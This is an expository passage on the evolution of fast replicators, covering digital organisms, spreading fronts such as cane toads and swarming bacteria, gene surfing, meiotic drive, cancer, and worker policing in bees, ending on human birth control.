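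*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* gives a formula for population growth on peaks shaped like a bell curve. With two traits and a mutation variance of half the squared width of a narrow peak, the population around that peak grows only half as fast as its best member. If the best member leaves three offspring per generation, the population grows 1.5-fold. A population on a peak ten times as wide grows 1.86-fold, even though its best member leaves only two offspring, so this second population takes over.

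Claus Wilke and colleagues tested this idea in Avida and published the results in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001). They started with 40 different ancestors and let two populations evolve from each. The two populations differed only in mutation rate, which was four times as high in one as in the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the population with the lower rate ended up with a dominant type that copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers then made the two members of each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. As they raised the rate, the advantage switched to the slower copier in every pair.

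Selection can also favour slower copying within one population. Wilke and Adami (2003) explain that when mutations are frequent enough, a population can raise its average fitness by becoming more robust to them, even as its members copy themselves more slowly.

*Evolved digital ecosystems* (2013) notes that not everyone is satisfied that findings about programs carry over to biological species. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* (Stepney, 2025) sets out requirements for life and reports that no virtual system has yet met all of them. In this case, though, later experiments with viruses independently confirmed that flatter types can win. The condition for their success is still demanding. In Avida, the fast types won when copying was accurate, and Lenski's bacteria have been getting faster for decades.

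### What the set-up rewards

In each of these systems, the experimenters decided what a replicator had to do to leave descendants. Spiegelman's group showed the effect of this choice by repeating the RNA experiment with a small amount of ethidium bromide, a chemical that partly blocks copying. After 25 transfers, the RNA had acquired three single-letter changes and was more resistant to the chemical. In Tierra, short programs had an advantage when every program received equal processor time, but Ray could remove that advantage by giving out time in proportion to length.

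The pace of change also depends on how the experiment is set up. In *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history* (2026), bacteria that were short of nitrogen became 56% fitter in 1,000 generations. Lenski's sugar-limited populations took at least 20,000 generations to gain as much. Researchers now exploit the effect of set-up on evolution. *Protein engineering* (2026) describes Spiegelman's work as a forerunner of methods that use evolution to produce useful molecules, for example by making a molecule's copying depend on how well it does another job.

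So copying speed wins where little else affects how many copies reach the next round, but not necessarily otherwise. In the yeast experiment, the experimenters determined whether the efficient strain would survive by choosing whether sugar arrived steadily or in pulses. This leaves open who or what will set such conditions outside the laboratory.

Efficient yeast cells can't foresee that their neighbours will finish the sugar, agree with them on a ration, or threaten to exclude any cell that takes too much. People can do all of these things, at least sometimes. But they can also use foresight to take resources first, so it isn't obvious that foresight would help slower multipliers. Experiments with RNA, bacteria or simple programs can't settle this, because those replicators can't plan or bargain.

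## What changes when a population spreads into new territory?

In Lenski's flasks, a bacterium's position made no difference because the liquid was well mixed and every cell had the same chance of being transferred to the next flask. When a population spreads over land, position matters a great deal because most of the unused food and space lies beyond the population's edge. A variant can claim more of it by multiplying faster or by getting there first.

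### How fast a frontier moves

The frontier, the outer edge of a spreading population, advances because individuals wander past it and multiply where they arrive. The standard model comes from Fisher (1937), in *The Wave of Advance of Advantageous Genes*. Fisher was interested in a gene spreading through a population, but the same mathematics describes a population spreading into empty land:

∂u/∂t = ru(1 − u/K) + D ∂²u/∂x²

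Here u is the density of the population at place x and time t, r is the multiplication rate where there is plenty of room, and K is the density at which growth stops. The first term on the right is growth, and the second is random movement, which on balance takes individuals from crowded places to emptier ones. D measures how much they move. After t years, an individual wandering at random along a line is typically about √(2Dt) from where it started.

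A population that starts in a limited area settles into a steady advance at the speed

v = 2√(rD)

The formula comes from the thinly settled edge, where crowding is negligible and growth is simply ru. If the density there falls off with distance as exp(−ax) and the whole slope moves forward at speed v, the equation gives v = r/a + Da. This speed is lowest when a = √(r/D), where v = 2√(rD), and a population that starts with a sharp edge ends up spreading at this lowest speed. The formula doesn't contain K, so the speed doesn't depend on how densely the population settles behind the front.

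If a population has a growth rate r of 1 per year and a diffusion coefficient D of 1 square kilometre per year, its front moves at 2√(rD), or 2 km a year. A variant with r 20% lower and D 50% higher would advance about 10% faster, at 2√(0.8 × 1.5), or about 2.19 km a year. In a well-mixed flask with unlimited food, this variant would fall from half of the population to less than 2% in 20 years, but on open land its front would be 19 km ahead after a century. Hanson's argument about the leading edge of space settlement also depends on this kind of speed.

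However, the faster variant can get close to 100% of the total only if it shares a frontier with the slower one and cuts it off from the empty land. Once the land behind a front is full, a population on a plain grows only as fast as its area, which increases with the square of time rather than exponentially. If the two variants spread over separate plains, the faster one would always hold about 1.2 times as much land as the slower one, and its share of the total would level off at 55%.

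### Giving up growth for movement

A new variant usually starts out rare, inside territory that others already hold. Déforet, Carmona-Fontaine and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution at the Edge of Expanding Populations*, worked out when it can still win the edge. They gave each of two types its own r and D and let them compete only for the same room. The newcomer takes over the front if its front speed when alone, v₂, is higher than the resident's, v₁. While it is rare, its share at the edge grows at the rate

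(v₂² − v₁²) / (4D₂)

For the variant in the example, this is about 0.13 a year, even though its multiplication rate is 0.2 a year lower than the resident's. Under the same condition, a variant that moves 50% more, as measured by D, can lose up to a third of its multiplication rate and still win at the edge. If it doubles D, it can lose up to half.

Déforet and colleagues sought to explain a real case in the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. When it swarms across soft gel, mutants with several flagella (the whip-like tails that bacteria swim with) keep appearing. These "hyperswarmers" have about twice the D of the ordinary type but multiply about 10% more slowly. They lose in a well-mixed liquid, but according to the formula, their front on gel should advance about a third faster than the ordinary type's, so they should win there.

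The researchers mixed ordinary cells with hyperswarmers at a ratio of ten to one, labelled the two types with different fluorescent colours, and filmed the colony as it spread. The hyperswarmers soon took over the edge, leaving the ordinary cells behind them with no room to grow. In the reverse experiment, ordinary cells placed inside a hyperswarmer colony never took over the edge, as the model predicted, even though they multiplied faster.

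In another test, the researchers implanted hyperswarmers at various distances behind an advancing front. Distance from the front affected the time to takeover much more than the number of cells did. That time rises in proportion to the distance but falls only with the logarithm of the number implanted, so even a large group may take too long to catch up if it starts too far back.

Under the formula, a variant that moves less can also win if it multiplies fast enough. Déforet and colleagues never saw this in their colonies and found only one laboratory example elsewhere. They suggest that most species have spent much longer competing in settled territory than colonising new territory, so their growth rates may already be near the maximum, while their movement can still improve.

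### The cane toads

In 1935, Australia introduced the cane toad to Queensland to eat insects in sugar-cane fields. The toads, which are toxic to predators and weigh up to 2 kg, have been spreading ever since. According to the Australian Research Council's *Faster, stronger, longer*, they advanced about 10 km a year from the 1940s to the 1960s and later more than 50 km a year. *Constructing an Invasion Machine* (Hudson, McCurry and colleagues, 2016) gives an increase from about 15 to 60 km a year.

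*Invasion and the evolution of speed in toads* (Phillips, Brown and colleagues, 2006) linked the toads' accelerating spread to leg length. Longer-legged toads moved faster and were the first to arrive in new areas, and toads at the front had longer legs than those in older populations. Toads at the front also move more often, go further each time and follow straighter paths.

In Fisher's formula, a fivefold rise in speed from movement alone requires D to rise 25-fold. D rises with the square of the distance covered between turns, so a toad that hops five times as far each night, in a random direction, has 25 times the D. In *An evolutionary process that assembles phenotypes through space rather than through time* (2011), Shine, Brown and Phillips report that the daily travel of toads at the front had risen three- to tenfold, roughly the increase needed.

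Shine and colleagues attribute this to a process they call spatial sorting. The toads that travel furthest in a generation end up at the edge, where the only mates available are other toads that travelled far. One parent may be there because of its endurance and the other because it moves in straight lines, and some of their offspring inherit both traits. These offspring are likely to be at the edge in the next generation. The front can therefore get faster for many generations without new mutations, because mating at the edge combines genes that used to be in different toads.

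Shine and colleagues argue that this is not natural selection in the usual sense, because it doesn't require fast movers to leave more offspring. They simulated a population in which the tendency to move had no effect on reproduction. That tendency had not changed after 500 generations in a fixed territory, but genes for moving were common at the front after 100 generations of expansion. Sorting alone concentrates these genes at the front without making them more common in the population as a whole. At a real front, however, early arrivals may also find more food and fewer competitors.

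It isn't clear that the leading toads do better overall. *The evolution of growth rates on an expanding range edge* proposes that low density at the front should favour faster multiplication as well as faster movement. But Déforet and colleagues list the toads among the species in which the leading individuals have lower birth rates, and Shine and colleagues report that highly mobile toads die sooner and that long-distance travel is associated with spinal injuries. Shine and colleagues lean towards sorting as the explanation, but say they lack the data to separate it from ordinary selection.

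The evidence on leg length has also become less clear. Hudson, Brown and Shine (2016), in *It is lonely at the front*, measured 3,094 wild toads from Hawai'i and Australia. Relative to body size, legs were shortest where toads had arrived 11 to 20 years earlier, and longer both at the front and in the oldest populations. Females had the longest legs at the front, while males had the longest legs in the long-established populations. The sexes have become more alike, possibly because a male that moves ahead of all the females cannot mate. Limb measurements were only weakly heritable, with estimates of 2% to 17%.

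There is better evidence that front toads inherit a faster way of moving than that long legs explain it. Hudson, McCurry and colleagues report that the offspring of front toads also disperse fast, and *The accelerating anuran* found that differences in hopping between front and core populations persisted in toads raised in captivity under the same conditions. Some of these differences may still be adaptations to climate, since the toads have moved from the wet coast into much drier country. *Similar Habitat Gradients Across Native and Invasive Ranges Elicit Divergent Evolutionary Responses*, published in 2026, compared toads in Australia with toads in their native range and found that the genetic variants associated with wet and dry places differed between the two.

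*Evolution of dispersal capacities during range expansion* (2025) reports a similar pattern in beetles invading the sub-Antarctic Kerguelen islands. Beetles from the invasion front had larger bodies and travelled further than those from the founding population, and beetles from a site of intermediate age were in between. In South Africa, invasive pines with lighter seeds spread further but have weaker seedlings.

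### Where slower spreaders win

In the model of Déforet and colleagues, the faster-moving type takes over the frontier, but the original type keeps the territory it held before the faster-moving type reached the edge. If the expansion goes on indefinitely, the original type's share of the population approaches zero while its numbers stay the same. If the empty land runs out, the original type may still make up a large part of the population, and because it multiplies faster, it could regain ground in places where movement no longer helps.

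Liu, Cremer and colleagues (2019), in *An evolutionary stable strategy to colonize spatially extended habitats*, showed how much this depends on the size of the territory. They put *E. coli* in the middle of a plate of soft gel and gave the bacteria 24 hours to fill it. They then took a tiny sample at a set distance from the centre and used it to start the next plate. They ran five series, which differed only in the sampling distance, for 50 cycles each, or about 600 generations.

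Bacteria sampled far from the centre evolved to spread faster, while those sampled close to it evolved to spread more slowly. Those sampled 15 mm from the centre stayed close to the original speed of 6 mm an hour. Growth rates hardly changed in any of the series, so the slow spreaders had not given up speed to multiply faster.

Spreading slowly can be an advantage near the starting point. When Liu and colleagues grew a faster and a slower strain of bacteria separately, the faster one had more cells at every distance from the centre. When they mixed the two, the slower one dominated the middle and the faster one the outside. Bacteria at the front leave offspring behind as they advance, and these settle and fill the ground. In a mixture, the strain that is better at staying with the front leaves fewer settlers near the start, and the slower strain's settlers use the food there.

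In the model that Liu and colleagues built to explain this, the speed that no mutant can beat is proportional to the growth rate multiplied by the distance at which the experimenter samples. A habitat twice as wide therefore favours spreading twice as fast. They tested the rule by changing the firmness of the gel and by switching to a poorer food, and both shifted the results in the predicted direction. The rule does not cover movement in a medium without the chemicals that the bacteria swim towards. There, the bacteria evolved to spread faster wherever the experimenters took the sample.

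Slower spreaders can even win at the front itself if members of the population need one another. Some populations shrink when they are too sparse, for example because individuals can't find mates or defend themselves alone. Biologists call this an Allee effect. In the model in *Evolution arrests invasions of cooperative populations* (2015), selection favours faster movement when the effect is weak. When the effect is strong and the density needed for growth is high enough, selection favours slower movement, because an individual that runs ahead reaches places with too few others to sustain growth. The fronts of such populations could slow down as they evolve. Fisher's formula instead assumes that the first arrivals multiply fastest.

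### Gene surfing and expansion load

Only a small part of an expanding population supplies the settlers for new territory, so luck has more influence there than in a well-mixed flask. Hallatschek, Hersen and colleagues (2008), in *Genetic drift at expanding frontiers promotes gene segregation*, showed this with two strains of *E. coli* that differed only in the colour they glowed. They placed a drop of about a million mixed cells on a plate and photographed the colony as it grew over four days.

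The centre stayed finely speckled with both colours, but further out the colony separated into solid wedges of one colour or the other. Cells from the wedges grew at the same rate as the original strain, so a growth advantage did not explain the pattern. The researchers calculated that only cells within about 70 micrometres of the edge, roughly the width of a human hair, were contributing offspring to the next layer. Although the drop held a million cells, only the descendants of the few that happened to be in that rim spread into new territory.

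Biologists say a variant "surfs" when it spreads over a large area because it happened to be on the advancing front. Even a rare variant can surf. In a colony that started with 95% of one colour and 5% of the other, two patches of the rarer colour grew into wedges that reached the outer edge. Yeast colonies also formed wedges, but more of them and with straighter borders. Several wedges can survive indefinitely in a round colony because the growing circumference moves their borders apart faster than the borders wander into each other. Along a straight front of limited length, the wedges would keep merging until one colour was left.

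Harmful variants can surf as well. A standard formula in population genetics gives the chance that a single mutant's descendants will eventually replace everyone else. For a mutant that multiplies 1% less per generation in a population that stays at 1,000, the chance is about 4 in 100 billion, so selection is almost certain to remove it. In a population of 50, selection is much weaker, and the chance is about 1.2%, compared with 2% for a mutant with no handicap.

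If this happens repeatedly as a front advances, the population there accumulates harmful mutations, a buildup that biologists call expansion load. *Dissection of the mutation accumulation process during bacterial range expansions* reports that experiments on spreading *E. coli* have confirmed this. The load can also slow the expansion. By Fisher's formula, a load that reduced r by a fifth would slow the front by about a tenth.

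Outside the laboratory, the effect can be harder to see. *Demographic history shaped geographical patterns of deleterious mutation load* examined a Pacific salmon that recolonised rivers after the last ice age. Fish further from the likely starting point more often had two copies of the same harmful mutation, and many mutations do damage only when both copies are present. But the total number of harmful mutations per fish did not rise with distance, because chance had eliminated some mutations and made others common, as theory predicts. Distance explained only 13% of the variation in how many harmful mutations a fish had in two copies.

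### When speed beats luck

An expansion can strengthen selection for speed while weakening selection on nearly everything else. In the *E. coli* studies, some expanding populations accumulated harmful mutations and others evolved to spread faster. Chance at the front is much less likely to override a large difference in movement than a small difference in, say, resistance to disease. Faster movers are also more likely to be among the few individuals that settle the next patch, which is the step where chance has its effect.

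Déforet and colleagues tested this by adding chance to the births, deaths and movements in their model. The type with the higher front speed still usually won, but when the speeds were close, the slower type sometimes took over, though less often in simulations with larger populations. So speed should evolve most reliably where the front holds many individuals, the variants have large, heritable differences in speed, and the population still has far to spread. If only a few individuals found each new patch, a modest speed advantage may be lost by chance before it becomes common.

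In either case, the fast variant may not reach the rest of the population. *Selective sweep probabilities in spatially expanding populations* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly considered populations that enter new land much faster than a mutant can replace its neighbours. The mutant can then spread only along the boundary and never sweeps through the whole population. When expansion is slow and selection is strong, it may have time to sweep through. Tumours and invasive species that are still displacing a resident competitor could be in this second situation.

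Terrain can also affect which groups spread. An obstacle can stall a group of microbes moving through soil or the gut whether or not it is the fittest, according to the 2026 review *Spatial structure*. In theory, a moderate number of obstacles can cause a "mutational meltdown", in which harmful mutations shrink a population, the smaller population accumulates more of them, and it eventually dies out.

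Fisher's smooth wave is also a simplification in another way. *The spread of non‐native species*, a 2025 review, notes that real invasions often advance in pulses and jumps, sometimes with several separate introductions. A toad carried across a desert in a truck may found a population hundreds of kilometres ahead of the front. Its descendants are ahead because of the truck, and may be no faster than the toads behind them.

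## What keeps fast replicators in check inside bodies and colonies?

If a cell in the human gut and all its descendants divided once a day, the cell would have a billion descendants within a month. Hardly any cell lineage does this. A worker bee could lay her own eggs instead of feeding the queen's young, but very few do. The parts of bodies and colonies could multiply at the expense of the whole, as the wasteful yeast did at the expense of the efficient yeast, but most don't.

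Bodies and colonies began as collections of separate replicators, which joined together in steps that biologists call major transitions in evolution. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) lists genes joining into chromosomes, microbes merging into the complex cells of plants and animals, single cells becoming multicellular organisms, and some of those organisms forming colonies. At every step, something had to stop the members from outbreeding one another in ways that would ruin the group.

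### RNA in droplets

Spiegelman's RNA lost its genes because shorter molecules copied faster and losing the genes did them no harm. Matsumura, Kun and colleagues (2016), in *Transient compartmentalization of RNA replicators prevents extinction due to parasites*, used the same copying enzyme to test whether small compartments could prevent such a loss. Their useful molecule was a ribozyme, an RNA that speeds up a chemical reaction. It cut up a second RNA, which then glowed orange. Mutants that had lost this ability were shorter and copied faster.

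In a single well-mixed tube, the ribozyme had disappeared by the fourth round of copying. In a second version, the researchers split the liquid into about a million droplets, let the RNA copy for three hours, pooled the droplets, and started the next round with a small sample in fresh droplets. The ribozyme lasted longer but had almost vanished by round seven. In a third version, a machine picked out the droplets that glowed orange, and only their RNA went into the next round. After nine rounds, more than 86% of the droplets with copied RNA still contained working ribozymes.

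So compartments alone only delayed the takeover. To prevent it, droplets full of parasites also had to leave fewer descendants than the others.

Parasites can gain share within every group and still lose share overall. In an invented example, group A has 90 useful molecules and 10 parasites, and group B has 10 useful molecules and 90 parasites. In both groups a parasite leaves 20% more copies than a useful molecule. But useful molecules help everything around them to multiply, so each useful molecule leaves three copies in A and only one in B. The next generation has 270 useful molecules and 36 parasites from A, and 10 useful molecules and 108 parasites from B. The parasites' share has risen from 10% to 12% in A and from 90% to 92% in B, but in the two groups together it has fallen from 50% to 34%.

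This works only if the groups differ. If both had started with half parasites, the parasites would have gained in each group and overall. Small founding numbers make groups differ by chance. Matsumura and colleagues began with about 0.4 RNA molecules per droplet, so most droplets were empty and about four in five of the rest started with a single molecule. If that molecule was a parasite, the droplet did not glow and the machine discarded it. In the ninth round, ribozymes made up 83% of the RNA when the researchers used 0.6 molecules per droplet, but only 28% when they used about seven.

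The method could also rescue a population that parasites had nearly taken over. In one case, the ribozyme's share rose from 19% to 92% in three rounds, although the parasite copied 1.46 times as fast. Parasites never disappeared, but selection between droplets kept them in check. In the model, the most common surviving parasite copied only 18% faster than the ribozyme, because droplets with much faster parasites ended up with too few ribozymes to glow.

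The sorting machine is a major limitation, since nature would have to select the groups without it. Matsumura and colleagues argue that groups with more useful molecules could export more RNA without anyone choosing them. Whether this works may depend on how much the groups mix. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Shows Environmental Mixing Drives Primitive RNA to Extinction* (2026) describes RNA that had coexisted with parasites for more than 240 generations in droplets that merged and split. When researchers moved the system to a flow reactor, the RNA lost its diversity and frequently went extinct.

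### One copy per division

Cells pass their contents to daughter cells, so their genes don't need to be pooled and redistributed. In *The first major transition*, Koonin (2026) discusses simulations of how genes could have become established in protocells, simple compartments that grew and divided before they contained any genes. Genes use up resources, so a protocell with genes can outcompete one without them only if some of those genes help it reproduce.

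When genes in the model could copy many times per cell division, fast-copying parasitic genes multiplied rapidly and used up what the cell needed to divide. The cells that carried genes died out, and empty cells took over. When genes copied once per division, cells with genes took over, and the survivors contained only useful genes. Under this rule, a gene multiplies only as fast as the cells that carry it, so it can become more common only if those cells do well. Vörös, Czárán and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics of prebiotic take-off*, describe a physical reason for genes and their compartments to multiply at the same rate. Genes that multiply faster than the membrane grows burst the compartment, and genes that multiply more slowly become diluted.

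The outcome also depended on how protocells divided their genes between daughters. When the division was random, a daughter occasionally received no parasites and founded a parasite-free line. When each daughter received an equal share, they all inherited parasites, and the cells with genes died out. Modern cells divide their chromosomes precisely. Koonin suggests that this became an advantage once genes had joined into a few large chromosomes, and that defences against parasites had to evolve alongside it. The rate of gene copying is an input to the model, so the model shows that cells would benefit from the one-copy rule but not how they first acquired it.

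### Fair meiosis and a gene complex that breaks it

Sexual reproduction lets genes in the same body compete again, because a parent passes only half of its genes to each offspring. A mouse has two versions of each chromosome, one from each parent. Meiosis, the cell division that produces sperm and eggs, puts one of the two into each sperm or egg. If meiosis is fair, each version reaches half of the offspring on average, and it can spread only if its carriers have more offspring than other mice. Biologists call a gene that reaches more than half of its carrier's offspring a meiotic driver.

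The best-known driver is the t-haplotype, a large block of genes on one chromosome of the house mouse. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* explains that a male with one copy makes equal numbers of sperm with and without it, but a poison-and-antidote system cripples the tails of the sperm that lack it. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) reports that 90% to 100% of his offspring inherit the block. Females pass it to the usual half of their offspring.

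With that advantage, the block should have reached every mouse long ago, since it is probably 1.5 to 2 million years old. The main obstacle is that mice with two copies die before birth or are sterile, depending on the variant. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* found that litters shrink from seven pups to four when both parents are carriers. Two carriers mate more often as the block becomes more common.

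If mice mate at random, carrier males pass the block to 90% of their offspring and all mice with two copies die, the block should stop spreading when two thirds of adults carry it. But Presgraves and colleagues report that the proportion of carriers in real populations ranges from zero to about 30%, so something else must be limiting it. One possible explanation is that some females mate with several males. Carrier males disable half their own sperm, which puts them at a disadvantage when their sperm compete with another male's.

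### The parliament of genes

When the t-haplotype cheats, most of a mouse's other genes gain nothing and lose the copies carried by the pups that die. The biologist Egbert Leigh (1971) argued that cheating genes in general harm nearly every other gene in the same body, because they reduce that body's reproduction. A mutation in any of those other genes that silences the cheat will therefore tend to spread. Since the other genes vastly outnumber the cheat, such a mutation will probably arise eventually. Leigh called this the "parliament of genes", though the genes don't coordinate. Each suppressor spreads only because its own carriers leave more offspring.

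Genes close to a cheat on the same chromosome are an exception, because they tend to be inherited with it and share its advantage. *Mendel's First Law* (Veller 2022) notes that biologists usually credit the suppression of these cheats, known as drivers, to genes that are not linked to them. In the t-haplotype, several stretches of the chromosome are reversed, which keeps the block from breaking up, so a great many genes are inherited together.

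*Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) models when suppression should succeed. The model covers genes that gain by distorting some trait of the organism, such as a gene on a fruit fly's X chromosome that disables sperm carrying a Y, so that the father has mostly daughters.

Suppose such a gene reaches 75% of a carrier's offspring instead of 50%, but reduces their number from 100 to 80. It now reaches 60 offspring instead of 50, so it spreads. Once every fly has it, a suppressor that costs its carriers 5% of their offspring will spread too, because they have 95 offspring and the others have 80. The distorter then loses its advantage and dies out. In general, a suppressor spreads if

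cost of suppressing < cost of being distorted

A distorter that did only 3% damage would escape suppression, but that is little harm, and the distorter is unlikely to stay so weak. Stronger versions are passed to more offspring and replace it, until the damage exceeds 5% and suppression becomes worthwhile.

New cheats keep arising, and suppressors take time to appear, so Scott and West also calculated a long-run average. Let k be the full strength of a distortion and θ the fraction of the genome that gains from it. If cheats and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, the average distortion is

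k × θ/(1 − θ)

By one estimate, θ is about 4% for the human genes that would gain from a surplus of daughters, so the average is about 4% of full strength. Genome size makes no difference, because a larger genome produces more cheats and more suppressors in the same proportion.

Fruit flies provide the best evidence. In *Drosophila simulans*, a gene called Dox disables Y-carrying sperm, so that more than 80% of a male's offspring are daughters. This rarely happens because another gene, Nmy, usually silences Dox. Nmy is a copy of Dox that the fly uses to make small pieces of RNA that block the original. Across wild populations of this species, suppression is stronger where the potential distortion is stronger. Laboratory populations with a driver have evolved suppressors, and crosses between species sometimes release previously unknown drivers. Scott and West also cite a case in which a suppressor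 of another sex-ratio distorter spread through its population in about five generations.

Their model does not cover the t-haplotype, which gains by disabling rival sperm directly. But suppression can work against drivers of that kind too. *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (Chang, Handler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 90 strains of fruit fly from one natural population and found that suppressors of one such driver were common.

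The rest of the genome does not always manage to suppress drivers. *Ancient gene drives* describes some that seem to have persisted at stable frequencies for hundreds of thousands of years. Transposable elements, pieces of DNA that insert copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome, make up the largest part of many genomes, and most of them are parasitic. Presgraves and colleagues add that the known drivers may be a poor sample, because a driver that is weak, suppressed or present in every member of a species is easy to miss. That makes it hard to say how often suppression succeeds.

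### Bodies that start from one cell

Nearly all animals begin life as a single cell, which helps keep fast-dividing cells in check in roughly the way small founding numbers did in the droplets. Suppose a mutation that makes cells divide too fast has spread to 10% of the cells that form an animal's buds or eggs. If the animal reproduces by shedding buds of 1,000 cells, almost every bud will contain some mutants, and their share can keep growing from generation to generation. If each offspring grows from one egg, about 10% of the offspring inherit the mutation in every cell and the rest don't have it at all. The mutant cells then have no normal neighbours to outgrow, and the harm they do falls only on bodies made of mutants.

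Because a body starts as a single cell, all its cells are also genetically identical, apart from new mutations. A skin cell that never reproduces still helps pass copies of its genes to the next generation if the body has offspring. This may be one reason multicellular life evolved many times, by what Koonin calls a relatively easy path.

Most animals have a second safeguard, the germ line. Early in development, the embryo sets aside the cells that will later produce eggs or sperm. A mutant liver cell may leave a billion descendants, but none will become an egg or sperm, and all die with the body. Plants have no early germ line, since their flowers grow from the same shoots as their leaves. But their rigid cell walls stop mutant cells from moving through the plant.

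Neither safeguard prevents a cell from multiplying within one lifetime, and cancer is the result. A tumour meets all of Lewontin's conditions, because its cells multiply at different rates and daughter cells inherit those rates. After 30 doublings, one cell becomes about a billion, or roughly a cubic centimetre of tumour. Ten more doublings would make about a litre. The body has defences against this, such as damaged cells that destroy themselves and immune cells that kill abnormal ones.

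These defences have a great advantage over tumours. Animals inherit them through the germ line, and natural selection has improved them over hundreds of millions of years. Each tumour has to evolve its way past them from scratch, because whatever earlier tumours evolved died with their hosts.

A few cancers have escaped this limit. Rainey describes tumours in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish whose cells pass from one animal to another and have become independent lineages that outlive their hosts and continue to evolve. But escape doesn't have to end in parasitism. In some experiments with microbes, mutant cells that exploited simple groups came to seed new groups, much as a germ line does.

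### Bees that eat each other's eggs

Honeybee workers can't mate, but they can still have sons, because they have working ovaries and, in bees, wasps and ants, unfertilised eggs develop into males. Whether a worker's genes spread more if other workers also have sons depends on relatedness, which measures how likely relatives are to share a gene through recent common descent.

A worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own sons and 0.25 to the queen's sons, who are her brothers. To the sons of other workers it is

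0.125 + 0.25/n

where n is the number of unrelated males that fathered the workers in equal shares. If the queen mated once, this comes to 0.375, so a worker's genes spread better through her nephews than through her brothers. If the queen mated with more than two males, most workers are half-sisters and the figure falls below 0.25. Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males. A worker's genes would then spread best through her own sons and next best through the queen's, so she gains by preventing the other workers from breeding. Biologists call this policing, a term that covers any action by members of a group that removes the gain from reproducing at the group's expense.

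*Worker policing in the honeybee* (Ratnieks and Visscher, 1989) tested the prediction and found that workers discriminate strongly against male eggs laid by other workers. Only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son. *Reproductive conflict in honey bees* (Visscher, 1996) estimated that about 0.01% of workers lay 7% of the male eggs in a hive, and that other bees quickly remove these eggs.

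If workers' eggs rarely survive, laying them wastes time that a worker could spend raising relatives. Policing, in which nestmates kill these eggs, should therefore reduce how many workers lay as well as how many eggs survive. *Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) compared nine wasp species and the honeybee. In species where nestmates killed a larger share of workers' eggs, a smaller proportion of workers laid any.

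Kinship alone would not produce such restraint. Ratnieks and Wenseleers (2008), in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate how many workers should lay eggs in a large colony without policing. If r is the relatedness between workers, the proportion is

(1 − r)/(1 + r)

This gives 14% for full sisters (r = 0.75) and 54% for honeybees (r = 0.3). When a honeybee colony loses its queen, policing stops and about 40% of workers lay eggs. In colonies with a queen, between 0.01% and 0.1% do.

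Policing may not explain that whole difference, because losing a queen changes other things too. In the common wasp, for instance, the queen's chemical signals also suppress workers' reproduction directly (Oi, Brown and colleagues, 2020, *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control*). But the ten-species comparison provides a second clue that policing matters. Kinship alone would predict that workers lay fewer eggs in species where they are more closely related, and this was true in colonies without a queen. In colonies with a queen, they laid more. The most likely explanation is that close relatives police one another less.

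Biologists still disagree about why policing evolved. In *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, Hammond and Keller (2004) contrast the relatedness explanation with an efficiency explanation, in which policing spreads because colonies with many egg-laying workers get less done. Across 50 species, they found no sign that relatedness affected the share of males that were workers' sons. A later comparison of 90 species did find an effect, with workers' sons making up 0.14% of males where relatedness favoured policing and 14% where it did not. But some species police even though their queens mate only once, so relatedness can't be the whole explanation.

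### What effective control requires

A part of a body or colony has little to gain from multiplying at the group's expense if it can leave descendants only through the group. The one-copy rule, fair meiosis and the germ line all create this dependence. Sanctions can create it even between different species. Soybean plants cut off resources to root nodules whose bacteria don't supply nitrogen, so the bacteria do better by supplying it.

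Sanctions depend on detecting cheats. Queens of the common wasp mark their eggs chemically, and workers destroy eggs without the mark. Some workers of the Cape honeybee lay eggs that escape policing in the colonies of another subspecies, possibly because the eggs mimic a queen's. *Melipona* stingless bees rear future queens and future workers in identical closed cells, so workers cannot ration food to control which larvae become queens. Up to 20% of the females develop into queens, although a colony needs only one or two a year. The workers kill the surplus queens, but only after the colony has used resources to raise them.

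Punishment must also do less harm than the cheating it prevents. Early experiments suggested that honeybee workers destroyed about 98% of workers' eggs but also half of the queen's, an error rate that would have badly harmed the colony. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* found that when researchers left the queen's eggs where she had laid them, workers wrongly removed 9.6% of those in cells for males and 4.1% of those in cells for workers over two days. The queen soon replaced most of them, so after three days only about one cell in 65 still lacked a replacement egg.

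Even policing that takes few resources can decay, because mutations that weaken it arise like any others. Competition between groups can then remove the badly policed ones, as the sorting machine removed droplets that had no working ribozymes. A single world authority would have no rivals to replace it if its policing decayed. It is less clear how strongly competition between groups acts on real insects. Colonies without policing waste labour on surplus eggs and fights, but Ratnieks and Wenseleers list it as an open question whether coercion helps a species compete with others.

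Most of this control is not centrally directed. A suppressor gene acts only in the body it is in, and a worker that eats an egg needs no instructions from the queen. Control is more centralized in some colonies, especially small ones, where the queen often does the policing herself. In the paper wasp *Polistes chinensis*, she kills up to 70% of the workers' eggs. A single queen could hardly inspect every cell in a hive of tens of thousands of bees, and she is also vulnerable, since workers can kill her, as bumblebee workers sometimes do. Even in the honeybee, policing depends partly on the queen. When she is gone, the workers stop policing, and the colony raises one last batch of males before it dies out.

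## Do the fastest-growing groups take over human populations?

Most honeybee workers don't lay eggs, at least partly because other workers would eat them. Many people, by contrast, limit their own reproduction without anyone forcing them, and contraception has made this much easier. The physicist Charles Galton Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, thought voluntary restraint would die out because people who limit their families leave fewer descendants than people who don't.

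### Birth control and those who refuse it

Darwin set out this view in *The Next Million Years* (1952). Defending the book in *Comments on General Osborn's Address* (1953), he imagined a contraceptive pill so cheap that anyone in the world could have it. People who took it would tend to have smaller families than people who refused it. In prosperous times, most children in the larger families would survive too, so the refusers' descendants would make up a growing share of the population.

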